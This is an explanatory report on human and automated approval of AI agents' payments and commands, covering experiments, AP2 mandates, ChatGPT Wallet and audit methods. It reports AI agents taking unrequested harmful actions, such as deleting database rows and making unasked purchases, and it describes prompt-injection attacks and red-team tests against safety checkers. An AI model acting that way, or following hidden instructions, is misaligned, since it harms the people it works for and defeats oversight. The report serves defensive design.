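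Anthropic made one comparison of actual harm, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed such use of their data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker.

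Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and those who approved commands manually may have worked on more dangerous systems or given vaguer instructions. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode's percentage would fall even if the agent did just as much damage. The result agrees with the experiment but supports it less than the large gap might suggest.

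### Experiments with purchases and payments

Understanding a dangerous command in a coding session takes technical knowledge, whereas most people can understand a payment request such as "buy a $25 lounge pass". A payment also involves money that the approver or their employer will miss.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to approve or reject every action. They stopped 59.6% of the unrequested actions and wrongly rejected 5.9% of the necessary ones. Twelve of the 34 approved $12 travel insurance that nobody had asked for, and 11 approved a lounge pass.

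These participants caught about two thirds of the unwanted purchases, a far higher rate than the coding testers. Their task was easier in one respect, because seven of the 18 actions were bad and the study took only about 11 minutes. They spent no real money, and some may have thought the insurance was a good idea. In the four-interface study described earlier, where half the requests were bad, the catch rate ranged from 45% to 76%. The lowest catch rate came from the experiment with the smallest share of bad requests, as habituation would predict, but the tasks and the people also differed.

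Yan's study offers less support for the idea that fewer requests make people more careful. A second group of 35 people first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But when the agent asked to do something they had not requested, this group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action. The study does not show that writing rules made people careless, because the second group's rules determined which requests they saw. They felt as much in control as the other group did.

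An earlier experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), included larger sums. In it, 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, including two currency exchanges and the repayment of a $12,000 credit card debt. Some participants let the agent carry out its plan automatically, while others approved or corrected each action. With the agent's original plan, the debt was repaid correctly in 78% of automatic runs and 72% of runs with step-by-step approval, a difference that could easily be chance.

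Results were worse on the currency task. The user wanted two exchanges, but the agent's plan put both in one step and the agent carried out only one. None of the 64 people who approved each action under that plan ended with the correct result. Among people who could edit the plan first, roughly one in eight or ten did. Approvers see the payments an agent proposes, so an omitted payment gives them no request to reject.

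Step-by-step approval did help when the mistake was visible. In a travel task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the user's description, and approval raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is several years old, so its error rates are out of date, but the difference between a visible wrong choice and an invisible omission does not depend on the model.

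Tang and colleagues observed that participants almost always examined what the agent was doing when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. But examining a request may not be enough to catch a bad one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants' confidence was about the same on every task, although their ability to find the defects varied widely, and some misread the evidence they had collected. Approvers' belief that they check carefully is therefore a poor measure of how many bad requests they catch. The experiments' results also differ too much to supply a catch rate for a particular firm, so the firm has to measure its own with seeded tests, in which deliberately wrong requests are placed among real ones and blocked from executing.

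### Combining a person with an automated checker

If neither check catches everything, it seems natural to use both. Suppose that one catches a share *d*₁ of bad requests, the other catches *d*₂, and either can stop a transaction. A bad request then gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability of that is (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂), which gives:

Combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂)

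If two independent checks each catch half of the bad requests, together they catch 75%. False rejections combine in the same way, so if one check wrongly rejects 0.4% of good requests and the other 2%, together they reject about 2.4%.

Anthropic's experiment provides a test of the formula because the checker and the testers reviewed the same commands. The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the checker allowed. The other figures can be calculated from the totals.

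| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With the observed rates, the formula predicts a combined catch rate of 90.5%, but the actual rate was 89.6% (943 of 1,053). Adding a person therefore raised the checker's 89.0% by only 0.6 percentage points. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands the checker caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. Perhaps the commands the checker missed were also harder for people to recognize as harmful. A firm that adds a second check should therefore find out what share it catches of the requests the first check misses, since the second check's overall catch rate may be much higher.

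The person might add even less in practice. The testers and the checker worked separately, but in a real queue the employee might see only the payments that the checker has passed. If 0.5% of payments are bad and the checker stops 89% of those, the employee will see one bad payment in about 1,800 instead of one in 200. At forty payments a day, that is one every nine weeks. The employee will also know that software has already approved each payment, and may rely too much on this additional automated judgment.

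Letting a person decide whether to block what the checker flags can stop far fewer bad requests than using the checker alone, because a bad request is then blocked only if the checker flags it and the person rejects it. In the experiment, the checker flagged and the testers rejected 137 commands, or 13.0%. This is a low estimate, since a warning from the checker would presumably have made the testers more careful.

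One group in Yan's study used a version of this arrangement. An AI model reviewed the 18 actions in advance and sent ten of them to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Blocking all ten would have stopped every unrequested action, but also three of the 11 necessary ones. Instead, 44 participants decided on them from neutral descriptions. They approved most of the necessary actions the model had flagged, which raised the share of necessary actions that ran to 96.9%, but they also let through 46.1% of the unrequested ones.

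Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block clear violations and a person should decide only the uncertain cases. This division would keep more of the benefit. Anthropic's checker should never approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the company. To run one, the user has to leave automatic mode or carry out the action personally. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This alerts the user that something may be wrong, but it also lets a possibly tired person approve an action that the checker has just blocked.

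### Keeping the checks independent

An automated checker can share the agent's mistakes. If it reads the same altered invoice and the agent's confident explanation, it may accept the same wrong account. Anthropic therefore shows the checker only what the user said and the actions the agent is attempting, not the agent's messages or the material the agent has read. Separate software scans incoming material for hidden instructions and warns the agent. To succeed, an attack has to get past the scan and then lead the agent to propose an action that looks authorised to the checker.

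This independence means the checker cannot determine whether the agent took an identifier from a database or invented it, because it has no access to what the agent read. A payment checker built the same way would be unable to determine whether an account number came from the invoice. It could still compare the number with the firm's list of verified accounts, which is a better test than checking it against the invoice.

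Outside companies have tested the checker under attack. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the checker. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to mislead three newer Claude models through hidden instructions, some aimed at financial fraud, and none succeeded with the checker on. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no checker, so there was almost nothing for it to catch. In the same test, a checker made more difference to a more vulnerable agent. Attempts against OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

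Some payment checks do not need an AI model. In purchasing tests by Chen and colleagues, 112 of the 141 recorded scams were repeat charges or prices above the seller's list price. A program can compare a new charge with earlier receipts and a quote with the listed price, and instructions hidden in an invoice cannot make it accept a duplicate.

### What only the person knows

The testers in Anthropic's experiment added little because they lacked special knowledge. They did not own the projects, and nothing suggests that they knew anything about the command that the checker did not. People shopping for themselves know what they meant to buy. When a manipulative website in Tang and colleagues' study added an extra item to their cart, 70% of them noticed and corrected it. One explained that they had intended to buy one item, not two.

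As an invented example, suppose that 80 of every 100 bad payments have faults visible in the firm's records, such as a duplicate charge, and the other 20 are for things nobody wanted. The checker catches 95% of the first kind and none of the second. The person catches 15% of the first kind and 70% of the second.

| | Faults in the records (80) | Unwanted purchases (20) | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
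| Checker alone | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| Person alone | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Either can stop | 76.6 | 14 | 90.6 |

The person catches about a third as many bad payments as the checker but still raises the total caught from 76 to almost 91. The formula for independent checks predicts only 82, because it leaves out that the person is especially good at catching the payments the checker misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the formula's prediction was too high.

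The checker's errors suggest that a person could help by clarifying what the user agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a piece of work, and the checker took this as permission for a step that overwrites the project's history. The user would know whether "clean up" included that step. A payment checker could make the same mistake with "settle the Marlow account", which might or might not cover a disputed charge. Anthropic still advises users to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure carefully themselves rather than rely on the checker.

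The choice of approver matters as much as the decision to have one. An accounts employee can see that an invoice matches an order for 1,200 cartons but may not know that the warehouse manager meant to order 120. The warehouse manager would notice the mistake immediately. A central team that approves every request is easier to train and monitor, but it has less of the knowledge that an automated checker lacks.

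People can also supply some of this knowledge before the agent proposes anything. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) examined when an agent should buy something without asking. Current models often went ahead when people would have wanted to be asked, even if the product suited the user. A light automated check on whether the evidence justified a purchase reduced this problem with far fewer interruptions than asking every time. People differ in which purchases they want to be asked about, and a few decisions labelled by the user were a better guide to this than any prompt or choice of model in the study. The study did not test the method on users' own purchase histories or in live shops.

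### Two-person authorisation

Firms have long required two people to authorise large payments, both to prevent theft and to catch mistakes. The rule stops a dishonest employee, or a thief with one employee's password, from releasing money alone. This works even if the second person is not especially observant, as long as they are honest and have their own login. How well the rule catches mistakes depends on how carefully both people check.

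If two approvers each catch 50% of bad requests and check independently, together they catch 75%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 30%, the same formula gives 51%, so the firm pays for twice the work and catches almost no more than one approver would alone at the original 50% rate.

Experiments suggest that people can check less when they share the job. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews several experiments in which people monitored automated systems. In two aviation studies, teams of two detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In studies of a simulated chemical plant, people verified fewer of the automated system's decisions when they shared the job. In one of these studies, two people together checked about as many decisions as one person working alone. Psychologists call this reduced effort social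 loafing. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise found that working in a team did not prevent automation bias.

In those experiments, both people worked at the same time, whereas a second payment approver usually acts after the first. That order could make the second check less effective if the second person sees that the first approved the payment and takes that as proof that it is sound. A firm can hide the first decision until the second person has made theirs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention. Rotation would also keep the same two people from getting used to trusting each other.

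Even a conscientious second approver is worthwhile only for larger payments, because the first has already caught many of the bad ones. If each independently catches 75% of bad payments, the second raises the share caught by less than 19 percentage points. Using the earlier figures of $0.50 per review and 0.5% of payments bad, and ignoring wrong rejections, the first review pays for itself on payments above about $133, and the second above about $533. If the second approver catches only 15% of the bad payments the first misses, the threshold for the second review rises to about $2,667.

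Two people are more useful when they check different things. For the Marlow invoice, the warehouse manager could confirm the quantity and whether the firm had agreed to pay anything beyond the order, while someone in finance confirmed the deposit and the bank account. Neither could assume the other had already checked the same details, and each would look for errors the other was poorly placed to find.

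## Tying the approval to the payment that is made

Suppose both checks work. The supplier admits that it forgot the deposit, and the firm approves a corrected payment of $3,600 to Marlow Cartons, account ending 2046, on 30 April. The approvers have agreed to a description on a screen, but the payment software will send the bank an account number, amount, currency and date that day. If those differ from the description, the firm will make a payment that nobody approved, however careful the approvers were.

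The approval screen can show the wrong details if the software behind it is faulty or compromised. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after its approvers signed a transaction that differed from the one on their screens. The details can also change after approval. If the software stores only "payment 317 approved" and looks up Marlow's account number on 30 April, a change to that number in the supplier file before then will redirect the money, and the approval will still look valid.

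### Safeguards for a single payment

The payment software should first create a record that fixes every detail that matters: the payee's name and account number, the amount, the currency, the date and what the money is for, including the items and quantities in a shopping purchase. The approval doesn't restrict any detail that is left out. An approval for "3,600" with no currency would also cover 3,600 pounds, and one that omits the items would cover anything else at the same price. The approval screen should take its contents from this record.

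The approver then signs the record digitally. Software computes a hash, a short value that changes if even one digit of the record changes, and signs it with the approver's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this secret key signed the record and that the contents haven't changed since. The secret key might be stored on the approver's phone and unlocked with a fingerprint.

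An approval should expire, because the facts behind it go out of date. Ten minutes may be enough for a price quote, but the Marlow approval has to last until 30 April unless the software sends the bank a dated instruction immediately. An approval should also work only once, so the software has to mark it as used in the same step that releases the payment. If the software checks first and marks later, two copies of the program could both find the approval unused and pay twice. When the bank does not answer, the software should find out whether the payment went through before trying again.

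Just before execution, an ordinary program should compare the outgoing instruction with the signed record, field by field. It also has to check for changes since the record was signed, because the signature would still be valid even if, by 30 April, another employee had paid the invoice by hand, the firm had removed the account from its verified list, or other payments had used up the monthly cap.

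Any change to the approved details should void the approval and require a new one. Applied strictly, this rule requires a new request even when a shop adds $3 for postage, and the extra requests make approvers more likely to approve out of habit. Letting small differences through can be expensive, though. For a firm that makes 10,000 payments a year averaging $400, a 1% tolerance would allow up to $40,000 a year to leave without approval. It is better to state a maximum in the approval request, such as "up to $205 including postage", so that the approver agrees to the leeway.

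These measures do little good if the agent can pay by another route. It should never have the bank login or card number, or the approver's signing key, which would let it approve its own payments. A separate payment service should hold the credentials and use them only for payments that match a valid approval. An agent that has followed hidden instructions could then still propose a bad payment, but the service would not make it without a valid approval.

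Finally, the payment should wait if the software cannot reach the record of approvals, just as it waits for an absent approver. Without the record, the software cannot check whether an approval exists or has already been used. But one failed database can then stop every payment the agent prepares, so the firm needs a way for employees to pay urgent bills by hand under its usual controls.

### The European precedent

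European payment companies have had to apply some of these safeguards since 2019, under the European Union's technical standards for strong customer authentication (confirming that the payer is really the customer). For online payments that need this authentication, the standards require dynamic linking, which means that companies must show the payer the amount and the payee and generate an authentication code specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code.

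In a typical banking app, the customer sees "€3,600 to Marlow Cartons" and approves with a fingerprint. The app calculates a code from those details, and the bank checks that the code matches the payment it is about to make. Someone who intercepts the code cannot use it to send €3,600 to another payee or €36,000 to Marlow.

The rule leaves two gaps that matter for agents. If a customer approves a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but it need not specify how much each payee receives. A firm that approves forty invoices in one batch should therefore tie the approval to each invoice's payee and amount itself. The rule also doesn't cover what the money buys. An agent could swap a pair of blue shoes for a red pair at the same shop and price, and the code would remain valid.

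### How AP2 links a purchase to its approval

AP2, the specification for agents' purchases, also ties the approval to the items being bought. Google announced it in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the transfer keeps the protocol independent of any one platform. The FIDO Alliance is now basing its own specifications on AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard, so the details may change.

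AP2 assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It therefore requires ordinary code, with no AI model involved, both to verify mandates and to run the screen where the user gives consent, which it calls the trusted surface. This screen could be part of a bank's app, a digital wallet, a phone's operating system or a separate part of the agent's own app.

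The current version, 0.2, has two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the agent gives it to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card, and the agent gives it to the companies that handle the payment. Either type can be closed, meaning it applies to one finished purchase, or open, meaning it sets constraints on a purchase the agent has yet to find.

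Some of these names have changed since 2025, and older ones still appear in AP2's *Life of a Transaction*. The Cart Mandate is now the closed Checkout Mandate. The Intent Mandate included a description of the user's goal in ordinary language, and the merchant decided whether it could meet the request. Its replacement, the open Checkout Mandate, contains constraints that software can test. The Payment Mandate has kept its name.

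AP2's documentation uses a $199 pair of limited-edition sneakers as an example. If the user is present to approve the final checkout, the purchase goes as follows.

1. The user asks the agent for the sneakers, and the agent puts them in a cart at the merchant's shop.
2. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the item, quantity, total, currency, and shipping and return policies.
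3. The agent gets a list of the user's payment methods from a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and selects a card.
4. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate and sends both to the trusted surface.
5. The trusted surface displays their contents. The user approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates and returns them to the agent.
6. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token. The token replaces the card details and is valid only for this purchase.
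7. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant.
8. The merchant compares the mandate with the current cart. If they match, it starts the payment.
9. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment.
10. The processor issues a signed receipt for the payment, and the merchant issues one for the checkout.

A hash of the merchant's signed checkout connects these messages. The Checkout Mandate contains the hash, and the Payment Mandate uses it as its transaction number. If the agent adds a second pair of sneakers after the user approves, the new checkout has a different hash and the merchant must reject the old mandate. For the same reason, a thief who steals the Payment Mandate cannot use it for another cart.

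The hash also protects the user's privacy, because the payment companies can match a payment to its checkout without seeing the items. A company could try to guess the items by hashing likely carts until one matched. AP2 prevents this by requiring a random element in the merchant's signature.

The bank, merchant or credential provider can still require a further check, such as the extra verification banks use for some online card payments. The user has to complete this check on a trusted surface rather than through the agent.

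Mandates may add little when the user approves the finished checkout. The AP2 specification notes that an ordinary online checkout, in which the trusted surface communicates directly with the merchant, can often serve the same purpose. Mandates are more useful when the user is absent, because the merchant then has no other way to verify what the user allowed.

### When the user signs constraints in advance

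The FIDO Alliance describes payments made in the user's absence as a key addition in version 0.2, although the 2025 text had already outlined them. In this mode, the agent first shows the user its interpretation of the request as a set of constraints, and the user approves them on the trusted surface.

In the sneaker example, the open Checkout Mandate allows one pair of a named model, in a women's size 9, from one merchant. The open Payment Mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to the same merchant and refers to that Checkout Mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and both expire after an hour. When the agent finds the sneakers at $199, it signs a closed version of each mandate with its own key and sends the open and closed versions together. The merchant and the payment companies check every constraint that applies. If their software does not recognise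 a constraint, they must treat it as failed.

| | User approves the final checkout | User signs constraints in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The exact items, total and card | Acceptable items, merchants and limits |
| Who signs the final purchase | The trusted surface, after the user approves | The agent, with its own key |
| What the agent can still decide | Nothing about the terms | Anything the constraints allow |
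| What the merchant and payment companies verify | The purchase matches the one approved | The purchase meets the constraints |
| Type of agent | Supervised | Autonomous |

Constraints limit the damage a mistaken or compromised agent can do. Under the constraints in the example, the worst result is that the user pays $200 for the right sneakers when they were available for less. A mandate for "any shoes from any shop, up to $200" would also allow a purchase from a fake Russell & Bromley website.

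AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that allows the agent to finish the task. An hour is enough to buy shoes that are in stock, but an agent waiting for a price to drop below $100 may need weeks. During that time the user may buy the shoes elsewhere or change their mind, so AP2 also recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates.

An open mandate can also allow repeated payments, with limits on their frequency, number and total, so it can serve as a standing permission for the monthly hosting bill described earlier. Someone then has to track what the agent has spent. If the user allows cards from two credential providers, each provider may see only part of the spending, and the agent could exceed the budget without either noticing.

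The single-use rule for mandates is less secure in this mode because several carts might satisfy the same constraints, and a compromised agent might try to buy more than one. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse the mandate until it has a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But the agent's own software has to follow that rule, even though AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

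AP2's partial solution is to keep the receipts safe from the AI model. It also suggests having ordinary code control the agent's key and inspect each purchase before signing it. Payment companies may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. That check would be more reliable because it does not depend on the agent's software.

If a receipt gets lost, the agent has to wait, since it cannot show that the first attempt failed. The wait is inconvenient, but it prevents the double payments that can occur when software retries without knowing what happened.

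### What a mandate proves

A valid set of mandates and receipts is strong evidence that the merchant offered particular items at a particular total, that the holder of a trusted key approved the purchase or its constraints, and that nobody has altered those terms since. If the user was absent for the purchase, the set is also strong evidence that the agent named in the mandate made the final choice.

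AP2's documentation calls this "non-repudiable proof of intent", meaning that the user cannot later deny it. That is an overstatement because, as Wagman pointed out, a signature cannot prove that the agent understood the user. The agent drafts the mandates, so if it adds 72 unwanted eggs to the cart, the eggs will be in the mandate too, and the merchant will find that the two match.

A signature also doesn't prove that the user read the screen or that the screen was accurate. In one of AP2's examples, the agent sends the user's wallet the text to display, "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" for $150, separately from the mandates to sign. The wallet has to check that the two match, or the user could see the rabbit on the screen and sign a mandate for something else. A safer wallet would generate the text from the mandates.

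The strength of the evidence also depends on who holds the signing key. In one arrangement, a bank or other issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the wallet that holds it signs the mandate. In another, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user consents on the company's screen. In the second case, the mandate proves only that the company recorded the user's consent. AP2 requires the company to keep the key out of the agent's reach, but a merchant must trust that it has.

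Two programs can interpret the same approval differently even when the signature and the approval screen are correct. AP2 defines the limit on a single purchase in cents, so $200 is written as 20000, but one example in its documentation gives a limit of 100.50. If one program reads that as dollars and another as cents, their limits will differ by a factor of 100, and the signature will be valid in both cases.

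The merchant's signature has similar limits. It commits the merchant to an offer but does not show that the merchant is honest or that the goods exist, because a fraudulent shop can sign a checkout as easily as a real one.

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, lists three questions that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need answered: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Mandates suit these questions well because all three are about permission.

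Banks may not receive this evidence, because merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a customer told an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for all three to access this information. AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others, including how much weight a mandate carries.

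### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for adult subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. The wallet lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, buy things for their users. OpenAI built this supervised system with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the wallet handles purchases. Once a user has stored a card, the wallet shows them the contents and cost of each purchase and the card that will be charged. The user approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, and the wallet records what they allowed the agent to buy. The payment network issues a payment token only after this. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details.

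With this order, the agent has no token to spend until the user approves, and hidden instructions on a website cannot make it reveal a card number it never had. The security check also makes it harder for an agent, or a stranger who picks up an unlocked phone, to approve a purchase. It confirms who is approving but not how carefully they have read the list. Someone who unlocks their phone with their face dozens of times a day may approve a purchase just as automatically.

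According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems. Under AP2, by contrast, the merchant has to sign the checkout and verify a mandate. OpenAI's approach makes the wallet usable at far more shops, but an ordinary shop's payment page has no signed list of approved items to compare with the order. If the agent changed the size or colour after approval without changing the price, such a shop would have no reason to reject the order. The token's protection of the amount depends on the limits the payment network places on it. A token restricted to one merchant and one total could not be used for a larger purchase or at another shop.

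An approved purchase may still fail. OpenAI warns that some websites block agents unintentionally and that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases. Other companies block agents deliberately. Amazon does not allow agents to buy on its platform, and United Airlines said it would stop them from booking tickets. If one shop blocks the agent and it finds the same item elsewhere, the new purchase should need a new approval because the payee is different, even if the price is the same.

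OpenAI does not intend to require approval for every purchase indefinitely. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the company wants agents to have more control. Constantin adds that OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents handle purchases entirely, with limits on spending, categories or time periods.

That would make the supervised agent autonomous, and its safety would depend on how precise the limits were. AP2's constraints can name a particular product and quantity, but a category such as "groceries, up to $300 a month" leaves those choices to the agent. The 72 eggs would probably be allowed under that category. The wallet as launched would show them on the user's screen before any money moved.

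## Testing and auditing the approval step

A signed approval for the $3,600 payment to Marlow Cartons doesn't show whether the employee read the request carefully, or whether other payments went out without approval. Financial auditors face a similar problem when managers sign off monthly figures. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, found that 46 of 309 audits had too little evidence for the auditor's opinion on internal controls. This problem was one of the reasons. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review works. An auditor also can't conclude that a control works just because no errors turned up, so someone has to test it directly.

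Tests of an approval step have to show whether every transaction that needs approval reaches the approver, whether the payment the firm sends matches the one approved, and whether the approver catches errors. Each needs its own evidence, because a firm can do well on two and badly on the third.

### Whether every transaction reaches the approver

The auditor should start from the bank's records, because a payment that went around the approval step leaves no entry in the approval log. Every outgoing payment should match an approval, a standing permission, a rule that let it through, or a record of an employee paying by hand. Any payment that matches none of these bypassed the controls. Software can do this matching for a whole year's payments.

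The auditor can sample the payments that no person reviewed and reapply the trigger rule to each, using the version in force on the day of the payment. The sample should include some random payments, the largest payments, those to new payees, and those just below the threshold, where split payments tend to fall.

Bank records omit obligations that the firm has yet to pay, such as a non-refundable order, so the auditor also needs suppliers' order confirmations. Bank records also omit cards and wallets that nobody told the auditor about, which a list of every credential the agent holds can help identify. Hsu and colleagues expect that firms making such checks will be surprised to find permissions broader than the policy allows. The auditor can also have the agent attempt an unapproved payment in a test environment and confirm that the payment service refuses it.

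### Whether the payment matches the approval

After the bank has paid, software can again compare every payment with its signed approval, and look for approvals used late or more than once. The payment details should come from the bank, because if the firm's own software made a mistake, its records might contain the same mistake.

Random sampling is a poor way to check whether payments match their approvals. If an auditor finds no mismatches in 59 random payments, the firm can be 95% confident only that fewer than 5% of payments are mismatched, which could still mean hundreds in a year of 10,000 payments. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take 2,995 payments without a mismatch. It is easier to have software compare every payment with its approval and have the auditor test the software, for example by giving it altered records to find. A manual sample should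 concentrate on edited requests, retries, batches and approvals that waited for weeks, since these have more opportunities to go wrong.

### Whether the approver catches errors

A second person can recheck a sample of approved payments without seeing who approved them or how quickly. This may find kinds of error nobody had thought of, but it is a slow way to measure the approver's catch rate. If 0.5% of payments are bad and the approver catches 75% of those, about one approved payment in 800 is bad. A recheck of 400 would find no missed errors about 60% of the time, even if the second person caught every error in the sample. Seeded tests avoid this problem because the testers insert the errors themselves.

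The auditor should recheck rejected requests too. There are usually few enough to check them all, and the auditor can calculate the false rejection rate from the number that should have been approved.

### What the log has to contain

An auditor investigating one decision months later needs more than the approver's name and the word "approved". The following fields would let the auditor reconstruct the decision.

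| Part of the record | Fields |
|---|---|
| Origin | Transaction number, the requester's instruction, the agent, its model version and the person responsible for it |
| Proposal | Payee, account, amount, currency, date and purpose, with the documents the agent used |
| Rules | Version of the trigger rule, the checks applied and any automated checker's result |
| Display | The exact request on the screen, and which panels the approver opened |
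| Approver | Identity, role and number of requests already handled that day |
| Timing | When the request arrived, when the approver opened it and when they decided |
| Decision | The response, the reason, and the values before and after any edit |
| Execution | The instruction sent to the bank, the bank's reference and any retries |
| Outcome | Later refunds, disputes and corrections |

Suppose the employee had approved Marlow's original $4,800 and the firm discovered the overpayment in June. If the saved approval screen includes the $6,000 total, the auditor can ask why the employee accepted it. If the total is missing, retraining the employee would achieve little, and the firm needs to fix the approval request.

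The audit log in SAFR, the Singaporean design described earlier, includes the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome, according to Fintech News Singapore. Rajah & Tann Asia describe the log as append-only, which means nobody should be able to change or delete an entry. A log with only those three items would not show what the approver saw. The *Human review* guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each case in which a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. For payments, approved requests need just as much detail, because they include the errors that reviewers missed.

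### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues base their audit method on an Agent Reliability Profile, a written claim that an agent works reliably in one deployment. The profile specifies the autonomy tier, setting, classes of action and controls to which the claim applies. For the invoice agent, it might cover supplier invoices at one firm, where the agent may read, match and draft but not release payments, and a person approves each one at T2.

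Each part of the claim can be tested. The part about actions is false if the agent's login can release a payment, even if the policy forbids it. The part about controls is false if a spending cap exists in a document but not in the running software. The claim to be at T2 is false if the approval log shows that people accept requests by reflex.

To judge the tier, the auditor looks at how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject, and whether the screen showed the specific account and the consequences. The auditor also checks the quality of a sample of reviews and runs seeded tests. If approvers consistently accept by reflex, the auditor reclassifies the deployment from T2 to T3.

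A firm that only changes the label could have the weaknesses of both tiers. An agent designed for T2 may lack the triggers that make a T3 agent stop and ask for help, because its designers expected a person to read everything. The firm should either restore careful review or add the safeguards that T3 requires.

The evidence behind a Profile can reach one of three levels of assurance.

| Level | Source of the evidence | Example for the invoice agent | What remains unproven |
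|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | The firm's own documents and settings | A named manager signs a statement that every payment needs approval | Whether the approval step works |
| 2. Validated | The firm's tests of its own deployment | The firm runs seeded tests and tries to pay without approval | Whether an outsider would reach the same result |
| 3. Verified | The same tests, run by a qualified independent assessor | An outside assessor runs the tests and signs the report | How the agent compares with those at other firms |

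The overall level is the lowest level that any part of the claim has reached. If an outside assessor has verified the agent's permissions but the firm has only asserted that its approvers pay attention, the Profile is at Level 1. Even a Level 3 assessor needs the firm's approval logs, because a laboratory test can't show how the firm's employees behave on an ordinary workday.

Besides the changes of model, tools and credentials mentioned earlier, changes that normally void a Profile include a new setting, a more consequential class of action, the loss of an important control, a new owner and new ways for agents to delegate to each other. Moving the invoice agent into payroll or removing its spending cap, for example, would normally void its Profile. A new model also matters to the approval step because it may make different mistakes from those the approver has learned to look for. Hsu and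 colleagues' two worked examples expire after a month even if nothing changes.

The method has no tested cut-off for reflexive approval, and Hsu and colleagues say that the thresholds for turning these indicators into a tier still need field validation. They also leave open which log patterns show careful review, and whether seeded tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. A firm can use the method to find approval steps worth investigating, but a rule such as "under five seconds is T3" has no scientific basis yet.

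### What the indicators can hide

An auditor who sees only decision times could mistake slower reviews for more careful ones. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments, down from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest. The later proposals had probably spent longer in a queue and then received less attention.

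Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents' code had improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient generally. But that comparison does not separate habituation from improvement in the agents' code.

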